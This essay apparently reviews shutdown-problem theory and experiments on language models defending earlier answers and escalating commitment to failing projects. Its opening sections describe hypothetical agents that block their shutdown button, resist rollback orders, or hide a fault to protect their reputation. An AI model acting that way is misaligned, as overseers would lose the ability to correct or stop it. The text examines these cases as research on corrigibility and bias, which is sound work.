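However, the rule, taken literally, could make an agent refuse a sensible correction. Rolling back an expensive migration restores the company's old database but not the money spent. That is worse than never migrating, which the agent turned down at the start. If the agent can't rank the disappointing new system against the rollback, the rule forbids the rollback. A better version of the rule applies to whole plans and uses what the agent knew when it chose between them. "Migrate, but roll back if the system fails" may have been a good plan at the start, and an agent that now rolls back is following that plan.

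### Thornley's proposal

Thornley uses preferential gaps to try to design a useful agent that doesn't interfere with its shutdown button. In *The shutdown problem*, he proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get someone to press it. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence the button later. Another theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. An agent that is certain to leave the button alone must violate at least one of the assumptions.

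In separate work, Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that the agent ranks every pair of outcomes. His agent prefers one outcome to another only if it shuts down at the same time in both. If it will shut down on Friday, it would rather copy 8,000 records by then than 7,000. But it has no preference between shutting down on Monday and shutting down on Friday, however many records it copies in each case.

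This has to be a preferential gap, not indifference. If the agent were indifferent between copying 5,000 records by Monday and 8,000 by Friday, one extra record on Friday would make it prefer the later shutdown and give it a reason to prevent the earlier one.

The agent also needs a way to choose when it doesn't know which day it will shut down. Thornley proposes that it reject an action if some alternative is at least as good for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one. Suppose it can leave the button alone or use some of its working time to block it:

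| Action | Records copied if it shuts down on Monday | Records copied if it shuts down on Friday | Chance of shutting down on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5,000 | 8,000 | 90% |
| Block the button | 4,000 | 7,000 | 10% |

An agent that maximizes the expected number of records will block the button, because it then copies 6,700 on average instead of 5,300. Thornley's agent leaves the button alone, because blocking it means copying fewer records whichever day it shuts down. If blocking took no time and had no other drawback, this principle would not rule it out.

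Critics doubt that an agent would keep these gaps as it became more capable. If someone can lead it by steps to a worse option, training it to be competent might remove the gaps. The rule about options turned down is one answer, but as the agent makes more choices, the rule may settle more and more comparisons until the agent behaves as if it had a complete ranking. After swapping Old for New, for example, it behaves as if it prefers New to Old-minus. Similarly, if it has passed up a Monday shutdown with 5,000 records, the literal rule stops it from later choosing one with 4,000, so on that question it acts like an agent that wants to keep running.

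In 2023, Sami Petersen worked out a formal version of the rule that compares whole plans. He argued that an agent following it can avoid these losses without being forced to act as if its preferences were complete. This is plausible in the database example because the rule stops the agent from moving to Old-minus but still lets it go back to Old, and doesn't rank New against a database the agent has never considered. How much the rule restricts the agent's choices depends on which offers the agent has already faced.

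John Wentworth and David Lorell, also in 2023, gave a different reason to expect the gaps to disappear. They compared an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee in which each member can veto a change. Suppose the committee has two members, one who cares about search and one who cares about complete records. Two changes are equally likely to come up. One improves search by 10 points and makes the records 2 points worse, while the other improves the records by 10 points and makes search 2 points worse. If each member vetoes the change that hurts it, nothing improves. If they agree beforehand to accept either change, each gains 4 points on average. But the agreement also fixes how much search the committee will give up for better records, and vice versa, which fills the gap in its preferences.

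Such an agreement might leave the shutdown gap intact. Thornley's agent judges its performance separately for each shutdown time and ignores how likely each one is, so an agreement that only made a Friday shutdown more likely would benefit no member of the committee. But this assumes that training has already produced exactly the preferences Thornley describes, and those who expect the gaps to disappear doubt that it would.

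### Sticking to a project or to a promise

The same steadiness could help an overseer if the agent had already agreed to accept correction. Suppose that before the migration, the agent agreed to roll it back if the head of operations ordered it to, and the company spent $10,000 preparing and rehearsing the rollback. When the order comes, the agent could stand by either its decision to migrate or its agreement to roll back.

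If the agent has forgotten the reasons for both expenses, the $10,000 is evidence that someone thought a rollback might be necessary, just as the $80,000 is evidence that someone expected the migration to succeed. If the agent cares about its reputation, it has a reason to continue and hide the fault when its overseers reward only finished projects, but a reason to stop when they reward agents for keeping their promises.

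Nozick's argument applies better to the agent's promise to accept correction than to the migration. People can foresee that an agent partway through a project may want to finish it, and the promise is most valuable when the agent later disagrees with the order. But an agent convinced by Steele's reply might ask what it would gain by keeping the promise now. The promise would hold only if the agent valued keeping it, or if the company could carry out the rollback without the agent's help.

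Kelly's argument also favours the rollback, as long as the original aim was to have usable records and the old database serves that aim better. Doody's argument could favour either choice, because the agent can present itself as reliable if it rolls back, or as having picked the right vendor if it continues. The rule for incomplete preferences, applied to whole plans, allows the agent to keep its promise but does not require it to, so if the agent comes to prefer finishing the migration, it may do so.

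An agent that stands by whatever has cost the most will finish the migration, because the company spent eight times as much on moving the records as on preparing to move them back. So a developer who wants the agent to put the promise first has to train it to do that.

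## Do language models defend their earlier answers and opinions?

Only experiments can show whether language models tend to justify their past choices. In most existing experiments, researchers have a model write an opinion or answer a question, then check whether it sticks to what it wrote. These experiments don't involve money, a project or an order to stop. The approach comes from psychology, where some of the original findings are now in doubt.

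### Essays against one's own view

In 1957, the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when what they think conflicts with what they do. He argued that they often relieve it by changing their attitude to fit what they did. Two years later, he and James Carlsmith tested this by having participants do a tedious task, turning pegs on a board, and then paying them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reprints the results. On a scale from −5 to 5, people who got $1 rated the task 1.35, people who got $20 rated it −0.05, and a comparison group rated it −0.45. On Festinger's account, $20 was reason enough to tell a small lie, but people who lied for $1 needed another reason, so they persuaded themselves that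 the task had been fairly enjoyable.

Daryl Bem argued that such results occur because people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an outsider would. Someone who praises a task for $1 therefore concludes that she must have liked it. Bem's account is easier to apply to a language model than one based on discomfort, because it doesn't require the model to feel anything.

Later experimenters mostly varied choice instead of money. They asked students to write in favour of something the students opposed, such as higher tuition fees, and reminded some that taking part was voluntary while telling the others to start. The typical published finding is that students who felt free to refuse ended up closer to the position they defended.

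Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this finding with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their version on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had only ten people per group and found an effect of d = 2.4. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Two estimates of the usual effect in social psychology are 0.30 and 0.43. Most laboratories asked students to argue for higher fees. A third group of students wrote about a neutral topic.

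Students who had argued for higher fees were less opposed to them afterwards than students who had written about the neutral topic. Opposition did not differ significantly between students who had written voluntarily and those who had been instructed to.

Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones objected that the instructed students still reported feeling moderately free, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that nine earlier studies reported even more freedom in the instructed group and still claimed to support the theory. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer moved further towards the position they had defended. But the experimenters did not control how free each student felt. Sleegers and colleagues point out that students with strong views may have felt less free to argue against them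 and also been less likely to change them.

### Liking what one has chosen

The other borrowed design comes from a 1956 study by Jack Brehm, in which people rated items before and after choosing between two of them. Chen and Risen identified its flaw in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*. The chosen item's rating can rise, and the rejected item's can fall, even if making the choice doesn't change people's preferences.

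Suppose a woman likes a blue lamp at 7 out of 10 and a green one at 5, but her ratings are a little erratic and she happens to give both a 6. Because the ratings are equal, the experimenter asks her to choose between them. She will probably pick the blue lamp, since she prefers it. When she rates the lamps again, her ratings will on average be 7 and 5. The chosen lamp has gained a point and the rejected one has lost one, although she likes both as much as before.

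Researchers have since found ways around this problem. One is to have a comparison group rate everything twice before choosing, so that the choice can't affect either rating. Johansson (2013) used choice blindness, in which the experimenter secretly swaps the options so that people believe they chose the one they rejected. The false choice still affected people's later preferences, even though it gives no information about what they liked beforehand.

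Arad's repaired version also found an effect, as did a meta-analysis of the repaired designs by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, write that the mathematical proof in Chen and Risen is incorrect as stated, though a version of it holds. The evidence that choosing an item makes people like it more is now stronger than the evidence that freely arguing for a view makes people believe it more.

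### GPT-4o's opinion of Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, gave the essay task to OpenAI's GPT-4o. In their first study, the model wrote 50 favourable essays about Vladimir Putin, 50 unfavourable ones and 50 about a topic in statistics, each in a separate conversation. The researchers then told it that an unrelated task was starting and asked it to ignore the essay and give its true view. It rated Putin's leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic record and his vision on seven-point scales. Its ratings were higher after a favourable essay (d = 2.2) and lower after an unfavourable one (d = 1.8) than after a statistics essay.

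In half of the second study's 900 conversations, the researchers ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the other half, they said it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The table gives the model's average rating of Putin in standard deviations from the overall average.

| Essay | After an order | After a nominal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
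| About statistics | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Unfavourable to Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Most of the shift came from writing the essay itself. The gap between ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays was 1.76 when the model was ordered to write them, and choice widened it by about a third, to 2.32. Choice also raised the ratings by about 0.1 after an essay about statistics. With that rise subtracted, choice moved the ratings by nearly the same amount in both directions (0.29 and 0.27). Without the subtraction, its effect looks much smaller for unfavourable essays.

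Lehr and colleagues checked whether the model had written more persuasive essays when it had a choice. They had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity, and adjusting for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that the result also held for essays about the Chinese and Egyptian presidents.

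It is misleading to call the effects enormous by the standards of human research, as Lehr and colleagues do, because Cohen's d divides the difference between groups by the spread within them. Repeated conversations with one model are likely to produce more similar opinions of Putin than a group of people would, so the same shift gives a larger d. On the original scale, which is easier to interpret, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write a favourable essay than after choosing to write an unfavourable one, and his impact on Russia 2 points higher, according to Harvard. Those are still large changes for a model that had just been told to ignore the essay.

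The researchers also describe the model's sensitivity to choice as humanlike. It matches the textbook account of people, but not the results of the large replication, in which students changed their attitudes after writing the essay but changed them no more when writing it was voluntary. GPT-4o may have learned how people write about choice and belief, which may differ from how they behave. Its training text probably also included many descriptions of the classic experiments.

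### Continuing the text

A language model produces text that fits what came before, so a page of praise for Putin makes further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues accept that this could explain why GPT-4o's ratings of Putin changed even when it was told what to write. They argue that it can't explain the effect of choice, because the earlier text would influence the ratings equally whether or not the model had chosen its topic.

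But the text also includes the offer of a choice, which affects how much agreeing to write an essay reveals about the writer's opinion. Suppose half of all writers admire a leader. When they are free to refuse, 80% of the admirers and 20% of the critics agree to write a favourable essay, so a writer who agrees has an 80% chance of being an admirer. If they are ordered to write it and everyone obeys, the chance is only 50%. A model that has learned such patterns would continue with a warmer opinion after a free choice, even if it had no tendency to justify itself. This explanation is close to Bem's account of people, and neither study of GPT-4o rules it out.

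Matyas and colleagues asked what it takes to make a model behave like the people in the classic experiments. They had a small Google model, Gemma 2, play participants in three simulated experiments. In the basic version, the model received a character's memories and a summary of the situation, and wrote what the character would do next. In other versions, it first answered a series of questions based on a psychological theory. In the version based on Festinger's theory, it looked for conflicts among the character's attitudes, beliefs and behaviour, then picked a way to resolve them.

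The first experiment was Brehm's, in which the character chose between two items it had rated either similarly (a hard choice) or very differently (an easy one). The second was the dull task with the pegs, with the payments raised to $5 and $200 to allow for inflation. In the third, an experimenter tells a participant to eat a dead earthworm, leaves her alone with it for ten minutes, then apologizes for a mistake in the instructions and tells her she may measure the worm instead.

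| Measure | People in the original study | Bare model | Model following Festinger's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in rating of the chosen item, hard choice | 0.86 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| Rise in rating of the chosen item, easy choice | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Enjoyment of the dull task, small payment | 1.35 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Enjoyment of the dull task, large payment | −0.05 | 1.33 | 0.09 |
| Enjoyment of the dull task, comparison group | −0.45 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
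| Ate the worm when free not to | 80% | 0% | 60% |

Of these experiments, the worm experiment most resembles accepting correction, because someone in authority admits that an instruction was wrong and offers a way out of eating the worm. Most people ate it anyway, apparently because they had reconciled themselves to it. The bare model's characters declined to eat it in all 50 simulations.

Matyas and colleagues conclude that the humanlike results came from the steps they had added and not from the model alone. In one prompt for the Festinger version, they told the model that people usually rationalize completed actions instead of reversing them. They also adjusted the simulations by hand until the effects appeared. For example, characters kept turning the peg task into a mindfulness exercise, so the researchers gave them a memory of finding it tedious.

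This is only weak evidence against the findings about GPT-4o. Gemma 2 is a different model, it was playing characters instead of answering for itself, and none of those characters wrote an essay. Agreeing to praise the task may also have affected the bare model's answers. Its characters rated the dull task much higher in both paid groups than in the comparison group. Matyas and colleagues interpret this as a response to the money, but the paid characters had also agreed to tell someone that the task was enjoyable, which could have raised their ratings whatever they were paid.

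The results also suggest a risk for people who build agents, because the harness around a model can add reasoning steps much like those in the simulations. If the harness includes an instruction to reconcile each new plan with earlier decisions, the agent may be more likely to stick with those decisions than it would be without the instruction.

### The same question with the answer visible or hidden

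Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, ran an experiment that would be impossible with people. They asked Gemma 3 12B, another small Google model, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak's is 16.8 or 25.3. They recorded the model's answer and its confidence, based on the probabilities it assigned to the two options.

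They then asked again, with the model's first answer either visible in the conversation or replaced by "xx". Unlike a person, the model has no memory outside the text, so it had to start afresh when its answer was hidden. The new prompt also included advice from a second model, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out too. The prompt gave a figure between 50% and 100% for the second model's accuracy. The researchers had made up both the second model and its advice.

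Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its earlier answer, and in 32.5% when it could not. The effect is clearest when the model received no advice. In these cases it never switched when its earlier answer was visible, but switched roughly 12% of the time when the answer was hidden, because of chance variation and small differences in wording.

Seeing its answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply, because the model faced the same questions in both conditions and had the same prior inclinations about each city. Kumaran and colleagues call the effect a choice-supportive bias, psychologists' term for people's tendency to rate an option higher because they chose it.

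In Eyster and colleagues' model, an agent has nothing to justify until it learns of a mistake, so it should not become more confident when nothing new has happened. Yang's theory fits this result better, because his agent can start defending an action as soon as it has acted.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was simply copying the visible answer. They gave it a task on which it made no errors, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Averaged over all types of advice, the model changed the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its own correct answer, so it was not merely copying. Still, in about a quarter of cases it kept an obviously wrong answer that the conversation attributed to it.

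Another possibility is that models rely more on information in the conversation than on facts they learned in training. To test this, the researchers put everything the model needed in the prompt, which listed 400 invented cities with their latitudes. The bias was about as strong as before. The model switched in 17.2% of cases when its answer was visible and in 33.2% when it was hidden.

### When the answer comes from another model

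When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B that the first answer came from a different model of similar size, the bias disappeared. The model switched answers in 33.2% of cases with the first answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a significant difference.

This is a version of the test that keeps the facts the same and changes who made the choice, to separate protecting a past choice from weighing the evidence. Gemma 3 12B gave extra weight to its own earlier answer and none to another model's, which is hard to justify as good reasoning. Its own answer should give it no new information, since it could work out the same answer again from the same knowledge. The other model's answer could be useful, because that model may have different knowledge.

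Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a drive for self-consistency. But the prompts that attributed the answer to another model also included a warning that the model's accuracy was unknown, while the prompts about Gemma's own answer didn't mention accuracy. That warning alone could have made Gemma discount the other model's answer. A cleaner test would include the same warning in both cases or describe both models as equally accurate.

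If the result holds up, it supports the suggestion that a company should let a different agent decide whether to stop a failing project. It would also mean that an agent's tendency to defend its work depends on a label the harness controls. Many harnesses pass the full record of a task from one model to another, and the second model may defend the first model's decisions if it reads them as its own.

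### Giving way to contradiction

The same model never changed an unchallenged answer, but when the advice contradicted its answer, it switched in 85.0% of cases if that answer was hidden and in 39.2% if it was visible.

To judge whether this was too much, Kumaran and colleagues compared the model with an ideal reasoner that updates its confidence by Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time gives the other one. Its confidence should fall to:

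$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

The model should become less confident but keep its answer. When its answer was hidden, the model reacted to opposing advice 2.58 times as strongly as the ideal reasoner, on average. In this example, a reaction that strong would lower its confidence to about 0.37, and it would switch answers. When the advice agreed with its answer, the model reacted almost exactly as strongly as it should.

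The overreaction is most obvious with useless advice. On a question with two possible answers, an adviser who is right 50% of the time does no better than chance, so the model should ignore it. But when the model couldn't see its initial answer, it switched more than half the time after such an adviser contradicted it, unless its initial confidence was above 0.77. With an adviser who was right 70% of the time, that threshold rose to 0.96.

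Three other models showed similar patterns. The table shows how often each model changed its answer when the advice contradicted it, and how strongly each model reacted to the advice, compared with the ideal reasoner, when the model's own answer was hidden.

| Model | Switched, answer hidden | Switched, answer visible | Reaction compared with ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 times |
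| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 times |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 times |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not measured |

GPT-4o is the most extreme case. When it could see its earlier answer, it switched to the opposite one in only 0.7% of cases without advice, but in 83.8% when told that another model disagreed. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

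A model's attachment to its own answer and its overreaction to contradicting advice can cancel out. When Gemma 3 27B could see its answer and the advice contradicted it, its final confidence was on average almost exactly what it should have been. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was about 0.34 too low. Handing a decision to a model that had no part in it may therefore remove the attachment but leave the overreaction, so the new model gives up correct answers too easily when someone disagrees.

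Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may have made the models too deferential, a tendency known as sycophancy. They argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because a sycophantic model would overreact to agreement as well as disagreement, and it would not hold more firmly to its own answer when it could see it.

The model also gave way to worthless advice, so its readiness to give way may reassure an overseer without showing that it accepts correction for good reasons. In the records case, such an agent might agree that its choice of vendor was wrong as soon as the head of operations said so, even if she was mistaken and it had evidence that would have changed her mind. These experiments also don't show that the agent would stop the migration, because a model that gives up an answer about a city's latitude loses nothing and leaves no work unfinished. Experiments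 on investment decisions, in which a model has already put money into a project, are closer to that situation.

### Errors in a model's own output

In 2025, Ken Tsui described a related weakness he called the self-correction blind spot. He found that language models often corrected an error in a user's message but failed to correct the same error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of these failures, which suggests that the models could recognize the error but did not check for it.

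This need not involve self-justification. Tsui linked the weakness to training examples, which mostly show finished, correct answers and seldom show a writer noticing and fixing a mistake. A model trained on such examples may continue after an error because it has seen few corrections to learn from. A one-word prompt to reconsider was often enough to get a model to correct itself, whereas an agent protecting its past choice would have a reason to resist that prompt.

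The blind spot also helps to explain why a model can correct a planted error in one experiment and miss one in another. In the task with even numbers, Kumaran and colleagues invited the model to change its answer, and it usually did. Tsui's models were partway through a reply, and nothing prompted them to check what they had written. An agent copying records is in much the same position. It may overlook a sign of the duplicates problem in its own log for hours, then recognize the fault immediately when the head of operations points to it.

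## Do language models put more money into a failing project?

People find it hard to give up a project after spending millions on it. When people put more resources into a failing course of action because they chose it earlier, organizational researchers call it escalation of commitment. They have studied it in projects such as the Sydney Opera House, the Shoreham nuclear power plant and Denver International Airport. Experimenters have since tested language models for the same behavior, and their results depend heavily on how they wrote the scenario.

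### Staw's experiment and its successors

In the standard experiment, from 1976, Barry Staw asked people to make two business investments. Some participants chose the first investment themselves, while others took over from someone else. The first investment turned out either well or badly before participants made the second. People were most likely to put more money into the earlier choice when they had made it themselves and it had gone badly.

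Participants also wrote their names on every page of the case materials, which was meant to make them feel responsible. This may have reminded them that someone would read their decisions, so the result could reflect concern for their reputation as well as a private wish to have been right.

Martens and Orzen's experiment also points to responsibility, as does Guenzel's finding about acquisitions after the chief executive leaves. Eyster and colleagues note that forgetting can't explain Guenzel's result, because the costs rose only after the deal. Differences between chief executives are harder to rule out as an explanation, because companies don't replace their chief executives at random. A successor hired to fix problems may sell weak acquisitions whatever they cost.

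People don't always respond to sunk costs. Eyster and colleagues list studies that found an effect in business, consumer purchases, professional sports and auctions, but also four that found none, by Friedman, Ashraf, Ketel and Negrini and their respective colleagues. Ashraf's group was testing Eyster's earlier theory that people have a taste for consistency, so its result counts against a theory closely related to the rationalization model. A language model that doesn't escalate is therefore more rational than people only if people would have escalated in the same task.

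### o4-mini as the investor

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted Staw's task for o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. They ran four studies with 6,500 trials in total.

In the first study, the model played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. It read ten years of financial data and put $10 million into research at one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. The researchers then told it that five years had passed, reminded it of its choice and asked it to divide another $20 million between the two divisions. In half of the 2,000 trials, the model instead played a newly hired executive whose predecessor had made the first investment. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how much of the $20 million went to the division that received the first investment.

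| Who made the first investment | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 4.65 | 14.41 |
| A predecessor | 5.18 | 14.19 |

The allocation differed by more than $9 million depending on whether the results were good or bad. Who had made the first investment hardly mattered when the results were good. When they were bad, the language model gave $530,000 less to a division it had chosen itself than to one someone else had chosen, the reverse of what Staw found in people. The formal model also predicts the reverse, because a rationalizer in that model never overreacts to its own mistake.

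The $530,000 gap may have little to do with responsibility. When the model had made the first choice, the prompt also warned it that senior management was watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgement. The new executive got no such warning, and a threat to their job could make anyone quicker to drop a losing division. The two groups also didn't always face the same decision, because the model presumably picked whichever division looked better to it in the financial data, while the researchers picked the predecessor's division at random.

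Barkett and colleagues describe the model's behaviour as rational divestment. But the right split of the money depends on what each division would earn from further research, and a declining division may need research most. o4-mini may also have recognized a famous experiment, especially since the prompts for the new executive date the two decisions to 1967 and 1972.

The study's main limitation on the sunk-cost question is that the first investment was always $10 million, so it can't show whether the model would have stayed with a failing division longer after spending more on it. It does show that o4-mini didn't favour a failing division merely because it had chosen it, in a task that had led people to escalate their commitment.

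### o4-mini as an adviser

In the second study, a vice president had made the first investment and asked the model for advice on the next $20 million. He planned to reinvest in the same division in half of the trials and to switch in the other half. The table shows how often the model supported his plan.

| Results of the first investment | Plan to reinvest | Plan to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5.6% | 85.8% |
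| Bad | 0% | 12.6% |

Barkett and colleagues report that the model supported escalation in 26% of cases, but this figure also counts support for the plan to switch. The model backed only 28 of the 1,000 proposals to reinvest, and all 28 came after good results.

The rest of the table is strange because it conflicts with the first study. When a division had done well, the model usually supported moving the money elsewhere and almost never supported keeping it there. When a division had done badly, the model rejected most proposals to move the money. In the first study, the same model gave about 70% of the money to a successful division and about a quarter to a failing one. The model may have objected to some detail of how the vice president presented his plans, or the scoring may be wrong.

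The results for o4-mini as an outside adviser give mixed support to the idea of letting a different agent decide whether to stop a failing project. It never approved more money for a failing division, but it also rejected 437 of 500 plans to move the money out. A company that relied on its advice might leave the money where it was.

### Two copies of the model in conversation

In the third study, two copies of o4-mini exchanged three rounds of messages about an investment that had gone badly. In some trials they were peers who decided together, and in the others one was a vice president who decided alone after hearing from an assistant. The peers escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%), compared with 115 of 249 (46.2%) for the vice president.

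These rates are hard to reconcile with the first study. When the model acted alone after its own bad investment, it never gave the failing division more than $8 million of the $20 million. If escalation means giving that division more than half the money, the model acting alone escalated in none of its 500 trials. Adding an assistant who could only give advice would then have raised the rate to almost 50%. That is possible, but Barkett and colleagues don't say what they counted as escalation in this study, so the rates may not be comparable.

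The reported allocations also contain an error. The paper lists the average share of the money going to Consumer Products as 0.462 for the vice president and 0.992 for the peers, the same numbers as the escalation rates. Weighted by group size, these average 0.728, but the reported overall average is 0.487. The overall average fits the other statistics on how unevenly the pairs divided the money, so the group averages are probably wrong, perhaps copied from the neighbouring column. The escalation counts do match the reported statistical test. But without correct group averages, readers can't tell how much money the peers put into the failing division.

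If the effect is real, it could come from agreement rather than self-justification. Two copies of one model may tend to accept whatever either of them proposes first, and neither has the authority to overrule the other. Researchers could test this by having the first message in half of the trials propose leaving the failing division. If the peers almost always left it in those trials, the cause would be agreement rather than attachment to the earlier investment.

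### An executive with everything to lose

For the fourth study, Barkett and colleagues wrote a story designed to produce escalation. The model played a vice president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while another was gaining ground. His stock options depended on the declining division, and his reputation and job were at risk. He was also going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education. The prompt told the model that its decision would shape its future and legacy, and asked it to weigh the choice as a leader confronting sunk costs.

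Across 2,000 trials, the model gave the declining division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, or about $34.5 million. In 97.45% of trials, it gave the division at least 60%.

There was no control group. Barkett and colleagues compare the average with an even split, which isn't necessarily what the model would have chosen without the story. A control group would have needed the same two divisions but a different character, such as an executive who had just joined the company. The story also changes many things at once, so the result can't show whether the twenty years of support mattered more than the divorce.

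The model also only read that its character had made an earlier choice, whereas in the first study it picked the division itself and saw that choice in the conversation. The character's stock options depend on the declining division, which gives him a forward-looking reason to favour it. An executive who held the same options but had never supported the division might also send it money. That would be bad for the company, but the motive would be self-interest rather than a sunk cost.

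The number of trials makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The reported quartiles imply that at least a quarter of the answers were exactly 64.61% and at least another quarter were exactly 83.60%. The average and spread are about what one would get if nearly all the answers were one of these two values. Repeating one prompt 2,000 times shows reliably how o4-mini responds to that prompt, but gives little evidence of how the model would respond to a slightly different story.

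### Changing goals partway through

A game from research on human persistence allows a more direct comparison between people and models. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) rewrote the game as text and had each of five models play it 40 times. The player fills fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish and scores a point for each full net. A net can hold only one kind of animal, so a player who switches to another kind loses everything already in the net. On each turn the player sees how many of each animal are available. These numbers change gradually and sometimes jump.

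Suppose a net holds 100 animals and already contains 30 crabs. If a player can now catch 5 crabs or 20 fish a turn, filling the net with crabs would take 14 more turns, while starting again with fish would take only 5. The 30 crabs reduce the work that remains, but not enough to make finishing faster, so a player who ignores sunk costs should throw them away.

The researchers measured each player's indifference point, which is how much better switching has to be before the player is as likely to switch as to stay. It is zero for an ideal player, positive for one who holds on too long, and negative for one who gives up too early.

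| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it switched goals too rarely to measure. It abandoned its first goal in only 10 of the 40 runs, and only once in each. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, had the opposite problem and gave up too early.

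The people, Gemini and Qwen were about equally persistent, but Qwen filled fewer nets because it picked worse alternatives when it switched. Molinaro and colleagues therefore attribute Qwen's apparently human-like persistence to generally poor play. They also caution that Gemini may have seen the human data in training, since the data were public. GPT-5 ran at its minimum reasoning setting, which could have made it less likely to notice when a switch was worthwhile.

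Unlike the executive's story, this game involves no reputation or family troubles. Yet three of the models for which the researchers could calculate an indifference point stayed with their chosen animal too long, and Claude hardly ever gave its animal up. Models can therefore persist without a story that encourages it. But the game can't show whether they were protecting their earlier choices, because they always chose the animal themselves. Assigning the first animal would help distinguish attachment to a choice from mere repetition.

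Results from the same study's main experiment suggest that repetition is at least part of the explanation. Players tried to discover recipes for six potions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed with the same potion from one trial to the next 93% of the time, although it got the recipe right in only 7% of trials. GPT-5.4, a later model that played through a web page just as people had, stayed with the same potion 84% of the time and succeeded in 27% of trials. Both models could switch potions at any time without losing any progress, so a sunk cost can't easily explain why they stayed.

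### Measuring the bias and trying to remove it

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test that is closer to what Staw had in mind, because it changes only who made the earlier decision. The model reads about a past decision and evidence that it should have gone differently, then rates its intention to change the decision on a scale from 0% to 100%. One version of the prompt says the model made the decision, and the other says an independent actor did. A model shows escalation of commitment if it is less willing to change its own decision than the other actor's. The first decision is still only described in the prompt, so the model doesn't actually make it.

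Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, used that evaluation's collection of 30,000 tests to study GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They write that the earlier evaluation found models recommending that failing projects continue when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even when expected value favoured stopping. Their own results pool sunk costs with 29 other biases, each tested with about 100 pairs of prompts. Across all 30, the feature meant to trigger a bias moved the average answer by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Biases that push answers up can cancel out those that push them down, so these averages don't show how strongly any model responded to sunk costs.

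Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce the biases, first by adding an instruction to think carefully and consider only objective facts and expected outcomes. This lowered pooled accuracy by 4.4%. One of the largest declines, from 82.4% to 62.8%, was for the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. This bias is closely related to escalation. However, an answer counted as accurate if it matched the model's answer to a version without the trigger. The instruction could have lowered accuracy by changing the model's answers for some unrelated reason, without making its decisions worse.

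Their second method, activation steering, changes the long list of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. They compared these numbers for prompts that encouraged a bias and prompts that discouraged it, and treated the average difference as the direction of the bias. They then subtracted a multiple of that direction from the model's numbers while it was answering. For the group of biases that includes sunk costs, this reduced the share of biased answers by 27.9%, averaged over Llama and Qwen.

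But subtracting a random direction worked about as well. At the same strength, it lowered Llama's bias score by 0.111, compared with 0.121 for the learned direction. For Qwen, random directions worked slightly better. Almost any disturbance of this size seems to change some biased answers, so the method probably doesn't remove a specific tendency to escalate.

The disturbance can also reduce a model's general ability. Qwen lost 19 percentage points on average across 25 tests. Llama lost almost nothing, but it was steered at a strength of 0.1, while the large reduction in bias required 2.6. A developer who used this method to make an agent less stubborn might also make it worse at other tasks.

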